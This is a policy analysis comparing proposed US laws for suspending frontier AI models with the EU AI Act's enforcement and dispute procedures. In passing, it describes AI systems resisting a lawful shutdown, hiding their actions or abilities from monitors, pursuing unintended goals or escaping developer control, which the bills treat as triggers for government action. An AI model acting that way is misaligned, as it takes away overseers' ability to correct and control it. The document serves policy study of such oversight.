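The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June without a published threshold. Several proposals in Congress would supply different tests for such decisions. Two House bills would each let a different cabinet secretary suspend a model, under different conditions. Anthropic has circulated a draft that would leave the decision to a judge. A Senate bill would require developers to take part in government testing but would not give anyone the power to refuse a model.

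### Four texts and where they stand

The most detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It had 11 by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also on July 23.

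Anthropic's draft bill is private, and its contents are known only through press and law-firm accounts. Politico reported on it in October. A company spokesperson then told Reuters that it represents the proposals in Anthropic's policy framework from earlier in the year, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The oldest text is S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, by Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut). The Senate referred it to the Commerce Committee in September 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists no later action.

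| Part of the test | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 training operations | Computing power worth over $100 million, from a company earning at least $500 million a year from the technology | In the framework behind it, more than 10^25 operations, from the largest developers | More than 10^26 training operations |
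| Trigger | A present or impending catastrophic risk | An incident that has already occurred | A foreseeable, imminent risk | Failure to take part in testing |
| Numbers | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage, but none for loss of control | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None |
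| Deciding authority | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Nobody; the Energy Department runs the tests |
| Time limits | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable | None on the order | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | Programme ends after seven years |
| Review | Hearing at Commerce, then the federal courts in Washington | Petition to the Secretary, then the D.C. Circuit | The judge decides before any suspension | No review clause |

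The three introduced bills will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Lieu plans to push for the Kill Switch Act, and Trahan has published an outline of changes to the FRONTIER Act. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no consensus in early December on which core ideas should go into a final bill, and President Trump has objected to anything that could hinder the industry.

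A rival Senate draft by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not released the text when Semafor covered the draft in September.

The casualty figures in the table are only partly comparable, because the Kill Switch Act counts harm a system has already done, while the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft count harm it might do. The FRONTIER Act also counts serious injuries, which the Kill Switch Act leaves out, and its $1 billion figure covers damage to property but not a fall in share prices. None of the texts states how likely the harm must be.

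The bills also handle technical change differently. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to build an equally capable model, so a fixed threshold begins to miss models as capable as those it once covered. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations by regulation but could not lower it. Under S. 2938, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. The Kill Switch Act measures computing power by its market price, so the threshold in operations would rise as computing became cheaper, unless the Secretary of Homeland Security changed it in the required annual update. Anthropic's framework sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but according to Quartz (2026) it applies only to companies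 with more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research spending.

### The FRONTIER Act's two tests

Both tests in the FRONTIER Act depend on its definition of catastrophic risk, which is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of three ways. The model might help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon by giving assistance that is not publicly available. It might, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it. Or it might escape the control of its developer or user.

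Private assessors test whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary. At least every six months, the assessor reports on whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. If they are not, the assessor recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor then has seven days to judge whether it is adequate.

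A model that fails this assessment does not have to leave the market. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access to the assessor or failing to report, but none for failing the test itself. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so they might add a consequence for failing. As the bill stands, only the assessor needs a licence in the strict sense. Large developers must file a yearly disclosure statement and pay a fee before they develop or deploy a frontier model, but this is registration, since no official judges the model.

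The Secretary of Commerce applies a different test, which does not mention benefits. The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. This power covers every developer of a frontier model, including those too small to need an assessor. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need the Under Secretary's agreement.

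The two tests can give opposite results for the same model. If officials learned that a terrorist group was using a model to make a pathogen, the Secretary could suspend the model immediately, but an assessor could still conclude that its benefits outweighed the risk because it was speeding up medical research worldwide. Conversely, a model with little practical use and a remote chance of causing a disaster could fail the assessment, but the Secretary would have no grounds to suspend it.

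It is unclear whether "present or impending" describes the risk or the harm. A catastrophic risk can be present today even if the harm is years away. Read literally, the definition would therefore let the Secretary suspend any model that meets the basic definition of catastrophic risk, and the word "imminent" would add nothing. Other parts of the bill point to a narrower meaning. An assessor must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours if it falls short of acceptable mitigation "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk", which implies that a model can fall short without posing an imminent risk. A court would probably prefer the narrower reading, but the sponsors could settle the question by specifying whether the harm itself must be close.

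The Secretary can act quickly under either reading because a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary may skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, although the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, also runs the hearing. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding on current facts.

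Courts may set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful, but they may not review a provisional order until a final one follows. If Commerce let a provisional order lapse after 45 days, no court would examine the evidence for it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the section, or the Secretary's authority under the act, is unconstitutional. That exception may not cover a developer who does not challenge the law's constitutionality but says officials used it to punish criticism, as Anthropic argued against the Pentagon.

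### How two assessors could disagree

Suppose two assessors accept the same estimate that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 200,000 people, which is an expected 20 deaths a year. One assessor credits the model's medical research with saving 100 lives a year and passes it. The other fails it, counting only the five additional lives it saves each year compared with a competitor's model that offers nearly the same help. The bill does not specify what the anticipated benefits should be compared with, so it does not favor either method.

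The assessors could also disagree about the risk. If the second assessor put the chance of an attack at 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would fall to two deaths a year and the model would pass even on the narrow count of benefits. Another assessor might reject expected values and treat 200,000 deaths in one attack as much worse than the same number spread over centuries. Most benefits would also be harder to count than lives. To include faster software development or cheaper legal advice, an assessor would have to decide how much of either could offset a small chance of mass death.

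Under the bill, each licence applicant proposes a plan with its own benchmarks and metrics, so assessors need not share a method. The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate and also sets minimum requirements for assessments. Those requirements could narrow the differences between methods if they included a rule for counting benefits.

The bill gives assessors incentives to be both lenient and strict. A developer chooses its assessor and might prefer a lenient one, though the Under Secretary has to write rules on conflicts of interest. The bill also shields licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. But an assessor must lose its licence if models it verified turn out to lack acceptable mitigation, unless it identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry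 out. The Under Secretary can order another assessment to check a result, but the bill does not specify which one counts if they differ.

### Two hypothetical cases

In the first hypothetical case, an AI system acting against its developer's intent has caused 12 deaths and $150 million in damage. In the second, testers have found that a model could help someone build a biological weapon, but no incident has occurred. In both cases, all four texts are assumed to cover the models and their developers.

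| Text | 12 deaths and $150 million in damage | Help with a biological weapon, no incident |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce may act only if much greater harm could follow | Commerce may act if the risk is present or impending |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security may order a shutdown | Nobody may act, unless the model hid its ability from monitors |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge may act only if much greater harm is imminent | A judge may act if the harm is imminent |
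| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Nobody may order a shutdown | Nobody may refuse release; the Energy Department tests and reports |

The deaths and the damage in the first case each exceed the Kill Switch Act's threshold, so Homeland Security could order action "proportionate" to the incident, up to a complete shutdown. It would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block the order. The developer would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If Homeland Security did not answer within five days, the request would be denied automatically. The developer could also take the case to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date, and a developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

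Homeland Security would not need casualties to act, because the bill also counts as an incident any case, outside structured testing, in which a system interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, conceals its actions from a monitoring mechanism, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. None of these requires a minimum amount of harm. Many minor malfunctions might fit the last description, so the proportionality requirement would matter a great deal.

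Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would have to report the loss of control to Commerce within 72 hours. But 12 deaths and $150 million fall well short of 50 deaths and $1 billion. Even five such incidents, with 60 deaths in total, would not be enough, because the harm must come from a single incident. The Secretary would need evidence that something much worse could follow, such as signs that the system was still out of control and had access to a power grid. Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce would have to prove something similar to a judge.

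The result is the opposite in the biological case. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office, describes the Kill Switch Act as a power to slow or shut down a system that "can cause" catastrophic harm. The bill's text is narrower, since Homeland Security may issue an order only after determining that an incident "has occurred". A dangerous ability is not an incident, so Homeland Security could require the developer to maintain the technical means to shut the model down but could not order it to use them.

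The FRONTIER Act directly covers the danger that a model could help someone make biological weapons, as long as its help goes beyond what is publicly available. If a present risk is enough, the test results might suffice, but if the harm itself must be close, Commerce would need some sign that someone with bad intentions had access to the model or soon would. Anthropic's draft also covers biological weapons, but Commerce would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent before anyone had tried to use the model to make them.

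Under S. 2938, the Energy Department would test a model for the risk that a terrorist group or a foreign adversary could turn it into a weapon, and give the developer a formal report on the results. The developer could lawfully release the model whatever the report found, as long as it had taken part in the programme and handed over any code, training data or model weights the department requested. A developer that refused could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

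Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme because it combines a duty to provide information with a heavy penalty. The bill is also vague about when a developer has done enough to "participate". If a developer must wait for the department to finish testing, slow officials could delay a model's release without refusing it. The department would also have to recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress within 360 days, including any licensing requirements.

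### The exclusivity clause

Section 8(l) of the FRONTIER Act would make emergency orders the only lawful way for any federal department or official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The rule would cover any action that has the "purpose or effect" of restricting a model and is based "in whole or in substantial part" on such a risk. An action that broke the rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue in the federal trial court in Washington, D.C.

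The clause covers only restrictions imposed for certain reasons, so an agency could avoid it by acting for a different reason. It could say that the danger was serious but not imminent, or that the likely damage was $900 million. It could also cite a harm outside the bill's definition, such as foreign espionage or an unreliable military supplier. The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic would probably fall outside the clause, because the department's stated fear was that Claude would fail during operations. An export order like the one in June could fall inside or outside it, depending on whether Commerce justified the order by catastrophic risk or by a general policy on foreign access.

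An agency that believes a model threatens thousands of lives has to leave the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who must follow a procedure with deadlines, written reasons and court review. But an agency that claims to see a smaller danger can use whatever older powers it has, sometimes with far fewer safeguards. Officials would therefore have reason to understate the risk.

The phrase "in substantial part" is meant for such cases, since a developer could argue that the stated reason was a pretext. But the developer would have to convince a court of the officials' real motives, and the two courts that examined the Pentagon's motives disagreed. Secret evidence would make this harder. Even so, the clause would help developers under export control law, where they have little chance of challenging an order, because they could at least ask a judge to decide whether catastrophic risk was a substantial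 reason for the restriction.

If Congress also passed the Kill Switch Act, the two laws could work side by side in many cases. In the case with 12 deaths, Homeland Security could base its order on the past incident, which falls below the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The laws would overlap in graver cases. If a system had killed 12 people and seemed likely to kill hundreds more, the developer could argue that the real reason for a shutdown was the future danger, which only Commerce could act on. Homeland Security's claim to act would then be weaker if it expected a further catastrophe.

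Section 8(l) allows exceptions only in laws that expressly refer to it, and the Kill Switch Act does not. If the Kill Switch Act passed second, Homeland Security could argue that an earlier Congress cannot bind a later one and that the newer, more specific law should prevail. A court might agree, but the litigation would take place during an emergency. One sentence in either bill could prevent this dispute by stating which department makes the decision when an incident also reveals a continuing catastrophic risk.

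Even without the exclusivity clause, a developer could usually obey both departments by following the stricter decision. The Kill Switch Act requires the developer to preserve the model's weights. This should not conflict with an emergency order from Commerce, which can restrict development, deployment and internal use but cannot require the developer to delete stored weights.

Anthropic's draft has a broader ban. As CNA describes it, no department, agency or officer other than Commerce could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, whatever the reason. Commerce could only ask a judge of the federal trial court in Washington to order a suspension. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) gives the same account. An agency could not avoid the ban by giving a different reason, but it might argue that a limit on foreign users or government purchases is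 not a suspension.

Requiring a court order also changes who wins when the evidence is weak. Under the FRONTIER Act, Commerce can stop the model first, and a court later defers considerably to the department's judgment. Under Anthropic's draft, the model stays available until Commerce convinces a judge. This would protect developers from a hasty or politically motivated order, but would leave a dangerous model in use during the litigation, and a judge with no technical staff would have to assess the risk. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this arrangement after its dealings with both departments. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

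### State laws and the federal threshold

California's SB 53 uses the same thresholds as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic's draft also mirrors the California law's language, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. New York's legislature first set the threshold in its 2025 RAISE Act at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the state later brought the law closer to California's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office groups the California and New York laws with Illinois's SB 315 as closely related laws on frontier safety.

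The shared numbers have different legal effects. In California, they only define the dangers that a developer must assess and write about. In the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft, they also limit when the government may intervene. A high threshold does little harm in a disclosure law, where it only narrows what companies must publish, but in a law on emergency orders it prevents the government from issuing one against a system that could kill 40 people.

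Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside assessment or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office states that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois statutes, although the word "new" might seem to spare laws already in force. States could still enforce general laws, protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

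A state licence for frontier models would probably be invalid, since the ban on outside assessment covers any pre-release approval that a state requires to reduce catastrophic risk. A state shutdown power is harder to classify, because an order to stop using a dangerous model is not disclosure, assessment or incident reporting. Section 8(l) restrains only federal officials, so a state could argue that it may suspend a model after the Secretary of Commerce has declined to. The bill's sponsors may not have intended this, but the text does not clearly prevent it.

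On November 19, Trahan outlined a major change that would turn section 9 into "floor preemption", under which state laws survive if they are more protective than the federal law. She has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide whether a state law is more protective.

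Deciding which law is stricter could be difficult even for a simple duty. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the FRONTIER Act would give them 72 hours, so the federal deadline is stricter. But a state could keep the longer deadline and require reports on a wider range of incidents. A court would have to compare the laws either clause by clause or as a whole, and the two methods could give different results. A federal floor would also let each state add requirements, so a developer operating nationwide would have to meet the strictest rule on each point.

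### The case for and against a single gatekeeper

Obernolte argues that the FRONTIER Act would give developers "clear rules of the road" while protecting Americans from catastrophic risk. The sponsors' summary presents uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulation. Lieu makes a similar argument about emergencies. In his office's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, he says the federal government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Both congressmen would give the power to a single official, but in different departments.

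Technology companies mainly want one set of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said at a December debate that states could define AI products differently and that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect to do so. The FRONTIER Act would not remove this conflict, because section 9 expressly preserves state laws on age verification for minors. Small businesses would also gain little from the act, since few of them train frontier models.

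The association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Almost all of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. As Broadband Breakfast notes, the figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it is a poor guide to the value of replacing a few disclosure laws for the largest developers.

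State lawmakers object that Congress would restrict their power to regulate AI before showing that it can keep up with the technology. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze on state AI laws in the Great American AI Act, an earlier House draft, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who signed it, said that three years is "a lifetime in AI". The objection is stronger against the July text of the FRONTIER Act, whose ban on state rules has no end date. Charlie Bullock called the House draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it harmful on balance.

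Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections. He thinks courts can resolve direct conflicts between state and federal law under existing doctrine. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other advocacy groups also asked Senate leaders in September for a federal minimum that states could exceed. They added that the government must set binding safety standards itself (ARI, 2026). The FRONTIER Act only partly does this, because its Under Secretary would write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, but developers would choose their own risk thresholds.

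Anthropic's position has shifted with the federal proposals. It endorsed California's law, arguing that the law would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other developers already followed. In June, it opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed something at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its October draft would override state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. That meets the June condition only if the draft is at least as strong as the framework. The framework listed AI-accelerated AI development as a catastrophic risk, but press accounts of the draft do not include it among the grounds for blocking a model.

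Critics of preemption mostly want states to keep their power over disclosure, audits and consumer protection. They have argued much less for letting 50 states shut down frontier models. Fiefia himself would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. Congress could therefore give one federal authority the power to suspend models while letting states require more information from developers. Trahan's November outline would lead to roughly this arrangement.

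If Commerce is the only federal agency that can act, a mistaken decision to leave a model alone has no federal remedy. Giving several agencies vetoes carries the opposite risk, that they may keep a useful model off the market for no good reason. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary who licenses the assessors, and could ignore both the Under Secretary and the assessors when they warned of an imminent catastrophe. An assessor would have to refer such a danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the bill sets no deadline for the Secretary to respond.

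## The European Union's AI Act: one law applied by many authorities

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has the same wording in all 27 member states but leaves most enforcement to national authorities. One country may therefore ban an AI system that another considers safe. The Act's procedure for settling such disputes ends with a binding decision by the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission alone supervises general-purpose models.

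### Conformity assessment in place of a licence

The Act regulates AI mainly as a product. It prohibits a few practices and places its heaviest requirements on high-risk systems. High-risk systems include safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, and systems for sensitive uses, such as hiring and biometric identification. The requirements include rules on training data and human oversight. The provider (usually the developer) needs a conformity assessment, not a licence, before selling a high-risk system.

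Most providers of AI systems for sensitive uses will assess their own systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, which reproduces that part of the Act, only biometric systems in this group may need a notified body, a certification body that a member state has authorised to check products. Providers of biometric systems can still assess their own systems if they have fully applied harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request. If no such standards exist, the provider must use a notified body. AI in regulated products follows the product's assessment procedure, which often involves a notified body too.

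Where the law requires a notified body's approval, refusing it has much the same effect as refusing a licence. But the provider can choose its notified body, and two bodies could interpret the same requirement differently.

### The tests for systems and models

National market surveillance authorities police products already on sale. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, they must evaluate an AI system if they have sufficient reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act borrows its definition of risk, which has no numerical threshold, from the EU's general law on product checks. Under that law, a product presents a risk if its potential harm goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose.

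To restrict a system under Article 79, an authority must find both that the system poses a risk and that it breaks one of the Act's rules. An authority that remains unsure has to leave the system on the market. If a provider declares its own system not high-risk, Article 80 lets the authority check that classification and impose the high-risk requirements. A provider that misclassified a system to avoid those requirements faces a fine.

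For general-purpose models, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the dangers. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation among these dangers.

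The Commission can intervene after a model's release. Article 93 lets it require a developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. It can also require the developer to restrict or withdraw a model where "necessary and appropriate", and the Act sets no separate threshold of harm for that step. These powers took effect in August 2026, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

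| What the authority judges | Who judges it |
|---|---|
| A high-risk system before sale | The provider itself or a notified body |
| Most AI systems on the market | The national market surveillance authority |
| A system whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model | The AI Office, a part of the Commission, with some exceptions |
| A system built into a very large online platform or search engine | The AI Office |
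| A general-purpose model | The AI Office |
| A system that an EU institution uses | The European Data Protection Supervisor |

### When one country restricts a system and another objects

An authority that finds a breach first orders the company to correct the system, withdraw it or recall it. If the company does not do enough, the authority must take provisional measures in its national market, such as a ban. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states, giving its evidence and the company's arguments. The other authorities must report any objections.

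If nobody objects in time, the Act treats the measure as justified, and the other authorities must also restrict the system. A ban that starts in one country can thus cover the whole Union, whereas the EU's crypto-asset regime spreads permissions between countries. Silence also counts as agreement when US departments review export licences.

The Commission reviews the measure if there is an objection, and can also do so if it believes the measure violates EU law. Under Article 81, it consults the company and the authority that imposed the measure, then decides whether the measure is justified. If it is, every member state must restrict the system; if not, the first country must withdraw its measure. The deadlines are shorter when the alleged breach concerns a prohibited practice.

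| Step | Ordinary breach | Prohibited practice |
|---|---|---|
| Company corrects the system | At most 15 working days | At most 15 working days |
| Authorities or the Commission object | 3 months after receiving the notification | 30 days after receiving the notification |
| Commission decides | 6 months after the notification | 60 days after the notification |

The Commission's six-month period starts at the notification, so if an objection arrives on the last possible day, the Commission has only three months left. The Act sets no deadline for the national evaluation that comes before the notification.

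In a hypothetical case, a Danish company launches a hiring tool in January 2028, when the high-risk rules for such tools already apply. The company built the tool on another company's general-purpose model, so national authorities supervise the tool. On March 1 the Portuguese authority finds that the tool ranks older women below equally qualified men, and that the company has not taken appropriate measures against bias in its training data. It gives the company 15 working days, until March 22, to fix the problem. The company changes how the tool displays its scores but does not change the training data. On March 27 Portugal bans the tool and notifies the Commission and the other 26 EU countries.

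The Finnish authority has tested the same tool and found the same gap in scores, but it considers the gap small and the company's measures appropriate. It objects on June 20, a week before the deadline, and the Commission has until September 27 to decide. For up to six months after the ban, the tool is illegal in Portugal and lawful in Finland, although both authorities have applied the same sentence of the law to the same results. The company can comply with both decisions by not offering the tool in Portugal.

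If the Commission agrees with Portugal, the tool must also leave the Finnish market. If it agrees with Finland, Portugal must lift the ban, but the company will already have lost six months of Portuguese sales. Had Finland missed the deadline, the ban would have spread to the other 26 countries on June 27, even if none of their authorities had examined the tool. The company could not have prevented this by objecting, because only a market surveillance authority or the Commission can start the review. It would have had to make its case to the Portuguese authority and the courts.

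The procedure covers only restrictions. If Finland had tested the tool first and done nothing, Portugal would have had no decision to object to and would have needed to impose its own ban. The Commission therefore learns of a disagreement only after the stricter authority has acted.

A harmonised standard that set a maximum gap in scores might have prevented this dispute, since both authorities had the same test results and disagreed only about what was "appropriate". Such a standard would have helped less if the authorities had measured different gaps. Standards can also be wrong, and if the Commission upholds a ban and traces the fault to a standard, it must start a separate procedure to have that standard reviewed.

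*Article 82* covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. The national authority can act on the risk alone, and it may consider "other aspects of public interest protection" besides health, safety and fundamental rights. This wording is the closest the Act comes to the open-ended national-interest tests in British space law and Australian investment law. Perhaps for that reason, the Commission must review every such measure, even if no other country objects, but it has no fixed deadline. The article requires the company to correct the system throughout the Union but does not require other member states to adopt the same measure.

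### Why one authority supervises general-purpose models

Instead of using this procedure for general-purpose models, lawmakers gave the Commission exclusive powers over them, which the AI Office exercises. *Recital 162*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, explains that the purpose is to make the best use of "centralised Union expertise". *Recital 161*, another part of the preamble, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, aims to avoid overlapping responsibilities when the same company provides both a model and the system built on it.

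Two practical reasons support this choice. A single model can underlie thousands of products, so a national ban on it would disrupt all of them in that country, including those no authority had found fault with. Each of the 27 countries would also need specialists who could test a frontier model, and even the Commission has few of them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

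Giving one authority the decision prevents disagreements about the model, but not about the products that other companies build on it. In the Portuguese case, the AI Office could find the underlying model acceptable while Portugal banned the hiring tool.

The arrangement also makes the Commission the only target for political pressure. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes President Trump's threat that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law. If such threats made the Commission hesitate to restrict a dangerous American model, no national authority could use the AI Act to do so instead. A national authority can ask the Commission to investigate, and companies that build on a model can complain about its developer, but neither can force a restriction.

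### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, expanding the AI Office's role and postponing most of the rules for high-risk AI systems. The Official Journal published it on July 24, 2026, and it took effect three days later.

The original Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same provider had developed both the system and its general-purpose model. The Omnibus made this power exclusive and extended it to companies in the same corporate group and to AI systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise AI in several sensitive areas even where the system and model come from one company, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice, and certain systems that police, border authorities and financial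 institutions provide.

The division also depends on who uses the system. If a Portuguese employer used OpenAI's ChatGPT to rank job applicants, the AI Office would supervise OpenAI as the provider, and the Portuguese authority would supervise the employer. The two regulators could judge the same system differently, although each could penalise only the company it supervises.

A national authority that suspects a breach within the AI Office's jurisdiction can send it a reasoned request. The AI Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not. Before restricting a system, the AI Office must notify the authority of each country whose market the decision affects, but those authorities cannot veto the decision. The Omnibus also lets the AI Office inspect companies' premises, make their commitments legally binding, and impose daily penalties until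 they comply. The Court of Justice of the European Union can review the AI Office's decisions.

The AI Office has a new power that comes close to licensing. When a high-risk system under its supervision needs an outside conformity assessment, the Office is responsible for having the system tested before it goes on sale. The Commission must delegate the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. This power will mainly apply to biometric systems, since national authorities usually still supervise AI in regulated products.

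The Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for sensitive uses from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. Systems on the market before these dates are mostly exempt until their designs change significantly, so for a time two similar hiring tools may face different rules because one was launched a month earlier.

The Omnibus also added a prohibition, which has applied since December 2, 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general image generator is covered if such output is reasonably foreseeable and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Two national authorities could easily disagree about whether a particular filter is adequate. Because this is a prohibited practice, the Commission would have to settle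 their dispute within 60 days.

### The record so far

The Commission has not yet decided any dispute between national authorities under these articles. The procedure has applied only since August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, so even an ordinary ban notified on the first day would not require a decision until February 2027. The high-risk rules have been postponed, so authorities can for now enforce little besides the prohibitions and the transparency rules. No one knows how often they will disagree or whether the Commission will meet its deadlines.

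The main evidence of uneven application is the delay. Member states were supposed to designate their authorities by August 2025. In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council blamed the delay on national authorities being set up late and technical standards arriving late, but did not say which countries were behind. They also warned that, without timely standards and guidance, countries might interpret and apply the rules differently. The new dates give the standards organisations more time, but they may still not finish by then.

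Europe's clearest split over a frontier AI service came under data protection law. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, while the service stayed available in the rest of the Union. A similar split could happen again, because the AI Act leaves the powers of data protection authorities intact. The Commission can also use other laws. In January 2026 it opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, into the social network X over sexualised images made with its AI tool Grok.

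The Commission has not restricted or fined a frontier model under the AI Act. It did not yet have the power to do either in June, when the US Commerce Department's order cut Europeans off from Fable 5. In late August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one group of requests about safety, security and outside testing, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

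Developers offer different kinds of evidence that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to meet its requirements for models. Soares reports that Meta has not signed the code and that X signed only the chapter on safety and security. They all have the same legal duties, but the AI Office will have to judge Meta's own methods without the code as a common standard.

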